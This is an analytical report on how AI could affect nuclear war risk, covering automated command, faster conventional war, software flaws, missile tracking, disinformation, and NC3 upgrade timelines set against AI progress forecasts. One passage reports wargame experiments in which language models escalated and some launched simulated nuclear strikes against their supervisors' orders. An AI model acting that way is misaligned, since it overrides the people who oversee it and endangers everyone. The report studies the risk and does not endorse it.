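Suppose the United States and Russia each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. The combined chance is about 2 in 1,000. If Russia automated carelessly and tripled its own risk, the total would rise to about 4 in 1,000. If the United States did the same too, the total would be about 6 in 1,000. American caution would therefore still prevent a third of that risk, but it would not directly reduce the risk Russia had added.

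Su and colleagues argue that fear of being left behind by a rival's automation may push states to automate more. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that in 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested the United States might need its own AI-based Dead Hand because new weapons leave less time to respond.

Even if a rival used a computer to order a launch faster, a president would still have the same half hour to respond to a long-range missile. Perimeter has been public knowledge since the early 1990s, and the United States has announced no equivalent. During the Cold War, the United States relied mainly on people to solve the same problem. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some US commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders.

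The pressure to automate is stronger where missiles fly only a short distance. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for officials to confer, so Pakistan has a much stronger reason than the United States to automate at least the warning.

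Leaders may also automate nuclear command if they fear losing their weapons before they can use them. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about US technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. Slow upgrades to American launch centres would do little to reassure either country, because the tracking technology is separate and can improve sooner.

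Authoritarian leaders may still be reluctant to give up control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that they are even less inclined than elected leaders to hand over important decisions, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as an example. The history of Perimeter partly supports this. Soviet leaders accepted automation that would operate if they were dead, but they kept control of the switch and, if Surikov is right, their top general rejected a fully automatic trigger. A Chinese leader with only a few minutes to decide might refuse to let AI launch weapons but still rely on it to judge whether an attack was real.

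If a rival's automated system launched missiles by mistake, the United States would need to recognise the accident quickly. Better warning software could help officers distinguish a few stray missiles from the start of a large attack. A slow upgrade of that software would leave the United States less able to handle an error by a country that had automated faster.

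## How AI can affect nuclear risk from outside the command system

AI could change the risk of nuclear war even if nobody installed it in NC3, which is the strongest objection to the idea that slow upgrades limit its effect. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, wrote that AI could raise the chance of nuclear war without directly controlling the weapons.

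*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), published by the research organisation RAND, reports on three workshops in 2017 at which nuclear and AI specialists discussed the world of 2040. One group assumed that weapons in 2040 would resemble those already in development, because military buying is slow, but that AI could improve much faster. The group thought that applying advanced AI to those weapons would probably make a standoff less stable.

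Between 2024 and 2026, AI spread mainly through parts of the US military that don't have to wait for NC3 upgrades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) noted that the military already used AI to process satellite images and drone video. They presumed that it would also support intelligence analysis that could inform a decision about nuclear use. When they reviewed their argument in June 2026, they reported that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while lower-priority work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued.

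### Faster conventional war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest with AI. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, now combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets faster. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a May 2024 contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January.

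Most of that growth followed the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The Pentagon also wants to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services, an effort it calls joint all-domain command and control. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) proposes using AI to speed up commanders' decisions and approving some actions in advance, so that commanders can act as soon as a specified event occurs. One of its five lines of effort is integration with nuclear command, but the summary covers this in a single sentence and limits it to cases "where appropriate".

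In March 2022, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that the military had never fully separated conventional and nuclear command and never could, C4ISRNet reported. He was pleased that part of the joint effort served nuclear command, because conventional networks could give nuclear forces extra ways to communicate.

Conventional and nuclear command systems are so closely connected that the output of a conventional AI tool can reach nuclear commanders without any change to a bomber radio or a launch centre. Depp and Scharre give the example of a model that detects a missile being fuelled and could report either "fueling", which describes what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion. If an intelligence office chose the second label, an analyst might copy it into a report for STRATCOM, and nobody who certifies nuclear equipment would have examined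 the model. Depp and Scharre ask whether the military should require two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, to check each other.

Fast warfare could also raise nuclear risk without any false report. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article, describes how leaders might fear losing a fast conventional war before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch on warning, or give subordinates the authority to launch.

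Suppose US forces were striking 340 targets a day in a country with nuclear weapons, and 1 per cent of those targets, such as radars and communications sites, also served its nuclear forces. The country's leaders would have to decide three or four times a day whether the United States was trying to disarm them. At 34 strikes a day, they would face that decision about once every three days, and diplomats would have more time to explain each strike.

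Epic Fury did not test any of this, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The total also does not show how many of the strikes depended on Maven, or how accurate they were. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early uses of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

The official programme's slow progress is the best evidence against this route. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that, six years after the joint effort began, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment or measure progress. The services were working largely in isolation, and overly strict classification kept them from sharing data. GAO's three recommendations were still open. In 2026 GAO also recommended that the Army write a detailed fielding schedule and estimate the total cost of its next-generation command network.

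Maven has spread anyway. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the AI chief as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A shortage of secure computing may slow its spread, since officials told Harper that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. But the Pentagon adds computers to a data centre much faster than it replaces a fleet of aircraft.

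Some researchers doubt that faster war would lead to nuclear use. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence, and points out that leaders usually want to keep control of escalation, which gives them a reason to slow down when nuclear weapons are involved. This is a good argument about deliberate choices, but it is weaker for a war in which each side acts quickly because it expects the other to, and neither has decided to put pressure on the other's nuclear command.

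### Flaws in software that changes slowly

AI now helps people find software flaws faster than they can fix them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploit has probably doubled too.

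Fixes lag far behind AI's discovery of software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covered VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some fixes may be missing from the ledger.

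Long upgrade cycles make the gap worse. On average, the number of known but unfixed flaws in a system equals the rate at which people find them multiplied by the time it takes to fix them. Suppose people find ten flaws a year in each of two systems. If engineers fix the first system's flaws within a month, about one is unfixed at any time. If the second system's flaws have to wait four years, as a bomber's might for its next depot overhaul, 40 are unfixed. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the first system has about two unfixed flaws and the second has 80.

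Rushing to patch flaws can cause outages. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency suffered an outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026). An outage in NC3 could block a valid order, so the services have good reason to test a patch before installing it, even though the flaw stays open during testing.

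American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that attackers could use AI and cyber tools to compromise NC3 and disrupt a country's ability to retaliate. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an AI-found flaw this way. An attacker has to reach a flaw to exploit it, and the oldest systems are isolated from most attackers. The counts of AI-found flaws also come mainly from widely used software, which AI tools can examine freely. An outsider would first have to obtain a copy of the code in a system like SACCS.

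Defenders have an advantage because they already have the code. The Air Force could run the same kind of AI tool on its own software and find many flaws before an enemy did. Fixes would still have to wait for certification and for aircraft to reach the depot, so the Air Force would sometimes know about a flaw for years before fixing it. In the meantime, it could restrict access to the affected equipment and monitor it more closely.

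The connected systems around NC3, including suppliers' computers and networks that carry ordinary military messages, are easier to reach than NC3 itself. An intrusion there could raise nuclear risk even if it never affected a launch order. If a government found an intruder during a crisis in a network serving both its conventional and nuclear forces, it could not easily tell whether the intruder was collecting intelligence or preparing to cut communications before an attack. Better AI monitoring would find more intruders, which is normally good, but in a crisis it might also give leaders more alarming discoveries to interpret.

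### Finding missiles and submarines

Russia and China put many of their long-range missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. Submarines provide the same protection. If AI could locate these forces reliably, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might then build more weapons or launch early in a crisis.

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to be seen as capable to have this effect, and that one that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does. They add that Russia's return to large missiles in silos, which it would probably have to launch before an attack landed, seems to reflect worry about its mobile missiles. Part of that worry is older than modern AI, as a US project in the late 1980s tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with bombers.

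Even if a model identified a mobile launcher perfectly, attacking it would be difficult because the launcher could drive away while the weapon was in flight. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area would be only 5.6 square kilometres.

In RAND's model, an attacker would need three of the most powerful US submarine warheads, or five of a smaller type, to cover one launcher if the flight time were ten minutes. Cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two nuclear warheads, and with a flight of only a few minutes even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would have to base weapons close to the launchers, where the other side could see them, and its chance to strike would last only minutes.

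AI could help an attacker by recognising launchers and updating a weapon's aim in flight. The attacker would still have to find nearly all the launchers at the same moment, as Horowitz and colleagues also stress. The table assumes that a country has 100 launchers and that the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
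|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with missile defences might accept a few surviving launchers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts President Trump's January 2025 announcement of a large expansion of US defences, the "Golden Dome". Defences that stopped five missiles would make a 95 per cent success rate much more threatening. The assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently also matters. A camouflage method that fooled the attacker's model could hide every launcher at once, but if the model learned to recognise the camouflage, all of them could become visible together.

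The side hiding its launchers has an advantage over an enemy trying to find them with AI, because the enemy has few genuine wartime images of them and the hiding side can build decoys and change its habits. At RAND's second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that most machine learning methods are inherently vulnerable to manipulated inputs. A government that trusts its ability to fool the enemy's model may regain confidence that it can retaliate.

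Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks most radio waves and light, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that linked sensors could detect them in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But a day after being detected, a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be up to 220 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train AI to track submarines better than people do, but the article reports no result.

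The evidence so far is mostly about intentions and fears. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the military could apply the AI-supported intelligence it used in Iran and Venezuela to "left of launch" operations, which destroy or disable an enemy's missiles before they take off. Maven's 13,000 targets don't show that the military can do this against Russia or China, because many may have been fixed sites and Iran was less able than either country to hide or defend its forces.

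Geist and Lohn suggested that governments could reduce the fear by agreeing not to base suitable weapons near each other's launchers. Such an agreement has become harder to negotiate. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House. Better surveillance could also help, because a country that can see its rival's forces clearly has less reason to fear a secret attack. But both sides would need similar abilities, and Geist and Lohn expected the weaker side to become more suspicious otherwise.

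### False information in a crisis

Leaders learn about a crisis from advisers, intelligence reports, television, phone calls and social media. Much of this information never passes through NC3. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

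A false report has already led to a nuclear threat without AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which Israel threatened to destroy his country. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing further happened. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Asif had only posted a tweet. During a war, the same mistake might lead a minister to put forces on alert before anyone had checked the story.

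AI makes forgeries easier to make and more convincing, but even a good one can fail if people check it. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a fabricated video on a Ukrainian news site that appeared to show President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. He published a denial the same day. The video was poor, and Ukrainian officials had warned people to expect something like it. A better forgery of a private phone call would be harder to expose quickly, because the public couldn't help to check it.

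Large numbers of forgeries can do harm even if nobody believes any of them. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 alarming videos and messages in a week, 50 of them genuine, and have time to check 200 at random. They will find about ten genuine ones. If AI-generated forgeries raise the total to 10,000, still with 50 genuine, they will find about one. AI could also help them sort the material, but then they would depend on a filter that a forger could try to fool.

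If six news outlets report the same forged video, a busy adviser may treat the reports as six independent confirmations. Missile warning formally guards against this kind of error through dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from two independent types of sensor. Leaders have no equivalent rule for news and rumours. The commitment to keep a human in the loop doesn't help, because a misled president would still be making the decision.

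Leaders or their staff might also ask a chatbot what to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of experiments in which language models played national decision-makers. In the first, published in 2024, all five models tended to escalate. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In the second, published in 2025, some of 12 newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These were games with invented countries, and the companies have since replaced the models. The results don't show how an adviser would use today's models, but they are a reason to test a model before asking it about a real crisis.

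Forged information is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself. It can't make missiles appear on a warning screen, and governments can call each other directly, as Washington and Moscow have been able to do since 1963. It is more likely to matter earlier, when leaders are judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack. If it wrongly convinces them that an attack is coming, they may be more likely to believe a false warning from their own sensors.

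### How much each route depends on upgrades

The table puts the routes in order, starting with the one that depends least on any upgrade cycle.

| Route | What has to happen first | Effect of a slow NC3 upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Almost nothing, since forgers already have the tools | Almost none |
| Conventional networks and intelligence | Software approvals and more secure computing | Delays direct links to nuclear systems, but not reports that people pass on |
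| Tracking missiles and submarines | New sensors, and weapons based near their targets | Almost none, because other programmes buy this equipment |
| Flaws in NC3 software | An attacker has to find a flaw and a way to reach it | Leaves known flaws open for longer |

Conventional networks and tracking also depend on hardware, such as satellites and undersea sensor networks, that can take many years to build, so tracking will probably improve more slowly than the Maven software does. Fear of being tracked can grow much sooner, because a government that sees an impressive air campaign may assume that the same tools would work against its own missiles.

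Of the ways AI can affect nuclear risk from outside the command system, attacks through software flaws depend most on the upgrade cycle, and slow upgrades increase this risk. Replacing equipment faster would help only if the new equipment could also be patched quickly. If a new radio took four years to update, its flaws would stay open as long as the old radio's did, and an enemy could probably find them more easily if the same software were widely used elsewhere.

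## Upgrade dates set against the pace of AI

Forgers, hackers and conventional forces can use a new AI model almost as soon as they get it. Nuclear command systems will take longer to adopt one, and how much longer depends mainly on whether the model needs new hardware.

### The earliest date for each part

AI can enter a system when someone upgrades it. The earliest entry date is the start of the upgrade plus the time needed for development, certification and installation:

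*E* = *S* + *D* + *C* + *I*

AI could enter sooner if some of these steps overlap, but it will enter later or never if a programme slips or officials decide against using it in that system.

The estimates below are rough. They assume that officials start work in January 2027, and they are based on the schedules of the programmes in earlier sections.

| Part | Development | Certification or approval | Installation | Earliest entry date | Slowest step |
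|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fixed in a satellite, aircraft or silo | 4 to 12 years | Included in development | Up to 4 years | 2031 to 2043 | Development |
| Ground software for missile warning | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 24 months | 3 to 6 months | April 2028 to July 2030 | Testing and approval |
| Decision support at headquarters | 1 to 6 months | 3 to 12 months | Days | May 2027 to July 2028 | Security approval |
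| Tools outside NC3 | None, or about a year for a new tool | Varies | Days | Already in use, or late 2028 if a tool needs new money | Funding |

The early date for hardware is about 2031, when the fourth batch of low-orbit warning satellites should launch. The late date allows 12 years to deliver a major weapon programme, which is GAO's average, plus four years for a bomber fleet to pass through the depot.

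SciTec's work offers a check on the ground software estimate. The company won its contract in April 2025 and had added a new source of infrared data by October 2026, so the addition took at most 18 months. But testing could take decades longer if a commander insisted on proof from live data.

The order of these dates doesn't match the order of the risks. Hays rates predictive maintenance as a low-risk use of AI, automated sorting of information in command centres as medium risk, and decision support in a fast-moving crisis as high risk if people treat its recommendations as authoritative. Decision-support software runs on headquarters computers, so it could arrive in 2027, years before a new aircraft.

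### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives models the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

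The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so the error would make little difference to a comparison with upgrades that take years.

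The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Some doublings of AI time horizons are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

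### Converting delays into doublings

Between February 2018 and February 2019, the planned date for replacing SACCS, the network with the floppy disks, slipped by 18 months. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The new storage for SACCS came 21 months late, which is almost six doublings.

These delays did not affect AI in SACCS, which has little use for it. But an 18-month slip in a headquarters planning tool would leave the staff with a model five doublings behind the ones other people were using. Time spent on testing has the same effect. If the Space Force chose a model for its warning software in January 2027 and installed it in July 2030, the model would be almost 12 doublings old. Engineers could swap in a newer one before then, but they would have to repeat much of the testing.

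An old model may be as good a choice as a new one. Testers would know its flaws better, and a filter that rejects sunlight glinting off clouds doesn't need abilities like writing software. An old model is a bigger handicap in defending a network, because attackers can use the newest models they can get.

The wait for the E-4C command aircraft is much longer. If the first one arrives in January 2031, it will have taken 81 months from the April 2024 contract, or 22.5 doublings. The number of doublings depends heavily on the doubling time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or roughly once every seven months.

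| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Doublings in 81 months | Growth over 81 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 2.6 | 11.6 | about 3,000 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 5 | 22.5 | about 6 million times |
| 89 days (January 2026 estimate) | 6.2 | 27.7 | about 220 million times |

These rows are not forecasts, because there is no reason to expect any of the rates to hold for 81 months. The fastest and slowest differ by a factor of about 70,000. If the length of tasks that today's best models can complete started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months until January 2031, it would reach about 170 years of full-time work for one person. The measure would stop working long before then, because METR could not time people on such tasks.

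The calculation does show why officials can't specify AI in advance for a programme this long. If the E-4C's contract had named a model, a benchmark score or a type of processor in April 2024, any of these would already be out of date, at least four years before delivery. Even a one-year forecast is hard to get right. On 14 January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March she thought this much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so her guess may still have been too low.

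Writing AI into a hardware contract can also delay the hardware. The Pentagon has a rapid pathway for programmes meant to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes joined it between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, which slowed them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop such technologies separately, and the Pentagon agreed. For the E-4C, that would mean setting aside electrical power, cooling and a standard connection for a computer, and choosing the AI model close to delivery.

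### What forecasters expect

Some much longer forecasts are for a broader milestone, artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when such a system would exist, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the people who do the work.

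The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047, also assuming agreement before 2100.

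Other people expect much faster change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

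The panel answered before METR published that assessment, and one of its short-term forecasts already looked too low. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May, before it closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to give more weight to the earlier part of the experts' range, though it doesn't refute the 2050 median, since outperforming professionals in every office job is much harder than writing software.

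These forecasts matter little for headquarters software, which could be in use long before any of the dates they give. They matter more for hardware, because a terminal that reached the last bomber in 2043 could arrive after AI had overtaken most professionals.

### Whether AI could speed up the upgrades

If AI writes and tests software faster, it could shorten the upgrade cycle. BAE Systems (2026), a contractor that does this work, says it cut software delivery time on a support contract for the Air Force's nuclear forces from nine months to two weeks. Its examples are a faster way of connecting networks, cloud-based AI and automated review of contract documents. The company does not say that any of this software helps to transmit or carry out a launch order.

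Stanley, in *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*, describes how an Air Force team used AI to translate business programs from COBOL, a language from 1959, into Java. The models' first translations were often incoherent. The team also had to use AI to reconstruct what the programs were supposed to do, because the Air Force had lost the documentation.

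The Navy has a bigger version of this problem. A manager at one of its software centres said that some of its programs had 7 to 15 million lines of code, written over more than 30 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Using Generative AI to Help Modernize Legacy Software*. The code was classified, and the secure computers available to the centre limited which AI models it could run.

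In June 2025 MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* called language models "unproven" on the government's mix of complex systems and old languages, including the assembly language that SACCS uses. That was 17 months before METR's latest measurements, or almost five doublings at the current rate, so the incoherent translations have probably become less of a problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder 'Devin' Aims to Modernize Government Systems* reports that the Army and Navy use an AI coding agent that tests and fixes its own work before a person reviews it. Better models alone will not fix the missing documentation or the shortage of secure computers.

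In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026) argues that translating code is a much smaller job than modernising the platform it runs on. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells the computers that many old COBOL programs run on, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. But the SACCS replacement supports it, because the Air Force fell years behind schedule even though it chose a message system the Navy had already built.

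The time AI could save depends on how much of the schedule is software work. NORAD's 427M computer system, which was under test during the 1979 false alarm, was expected to take 155 months, and converting the software took 69 of them. If AI had made that conversion ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the project would have taken about 93 months. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because part of the delay came from unsuitable computers and scattered management.

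The E-4C would gain less from AI, because Sierra Nevada has to add antennas and computers to second-hand airliners and protect them against radiation (Losey, 2024, *Sierra Nevada gears up to build US Air Force 'doomsday' planes*). Finishing a missile-warning satellite early can also bring no benefit. If AI had helped Lockheed finish the first Next-Gen satellite a few months sooner, the satellite would probably have waited a few months longer for its rocket.

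Ground software falls in between. If AI cut its development to about a month, the earliest entry date would move from April 2028 to November 2027, and the latest from July 2030 to August 2029. Testing and approval would then take up most of the remaining time.

AI could shorten some of the testing too. An AI model could write varied test messages for a new device, and a simulator that processed ten a second would need only three and a half days to run the three million fault-free trials needed to show a one-in-a-million fault rate. If engineers then changed the device, they could repeat the trials without losing months. But the simulator would have to behave exactly like the real device, and simulation would not replace radiation tests of the hardware.

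The Air Force's independent software review could become weaker if programmers and reviewers both use AI. Suppose the programmers' AI leaves a dangerous flaw in 1 program in 100, and an independent reviewer misses 1 flaw in 10. Then 1 program in 1,000 goes into service with a flaw. If the reviewers rely on the same model and it misses the flaws it introduced, the figure could be close to 1 in 100. A different model might miss many of the same flaws, because the two may have been trained on much of the same code.

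AI does not speed up several of the slowest steps in an upgrade. The commands and services still have to agree on what they need, Congress has to provide the money, and the depot has to find room for the aircraft. Poor planning is also common across the government. MITRE cites a GAO finding that eight of ten critical old systems had no complete modernisation plan. AI coding therefore saves the most time on software, where the wait was already short, and much less on the hardware that delays AI integration the longest.

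### Choices that will outlast today's AI

Hays thinks it likely that the NC3 systems now entering service "may be operating in an era of superintelligence". He calls current designs wholly unprepared for this and wants planners to start working through scenarios immediately. If he is right, decisions made now matter even if AI is added to the hardware late, because an enemy could use a far stronger AI against the system from outside.

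His argument is strong for equipment that lasts for decades. The Air Force expects Sentinel to enter service in the early 2030s and stay until the 2070s. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the experts put the chance of it arriving before 2065 at three-quarters, so it would probably arrive during Sentinel's life. The argument is much weaker for a low-orbit satellite that lasts five years, since the Space Force will replace it several times before 2050.

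The timing of strong AI also affects which decisions matter. If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right and superintelligence arrives within a year or so, neither Sentinel nor the E-4C will be in service, and the nuclear force will still be using Minuteman III, the E-4B and whatever software the headquarters staff have started using. The most useful preparations would then be rules and procedures that officers can change in weeks, such as keeping direct displays of satellite and radar data. If strong AI arrives between the mid-2030s and the 2060s, the force will be using equipment whose designs engineers are settling now. Today's choices about silos, cables and aircraft would matter most in that case.

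Designers can't prepare for every ability a future AI might have, and trying to would add requirements to programmes that are already late. They can instead favour features that would be useful however AI develops, such as one-way data links from a silo's sensors and standard connections that let crews remove a model as easily as they add one.

The Space Force could also save the raw readings from its satellites and radars now, at little cost, so that engineers in 2035 can use them to train and test a warning filter. Otherwise the engineers will have to wait for new recordings or rely on simulated data.
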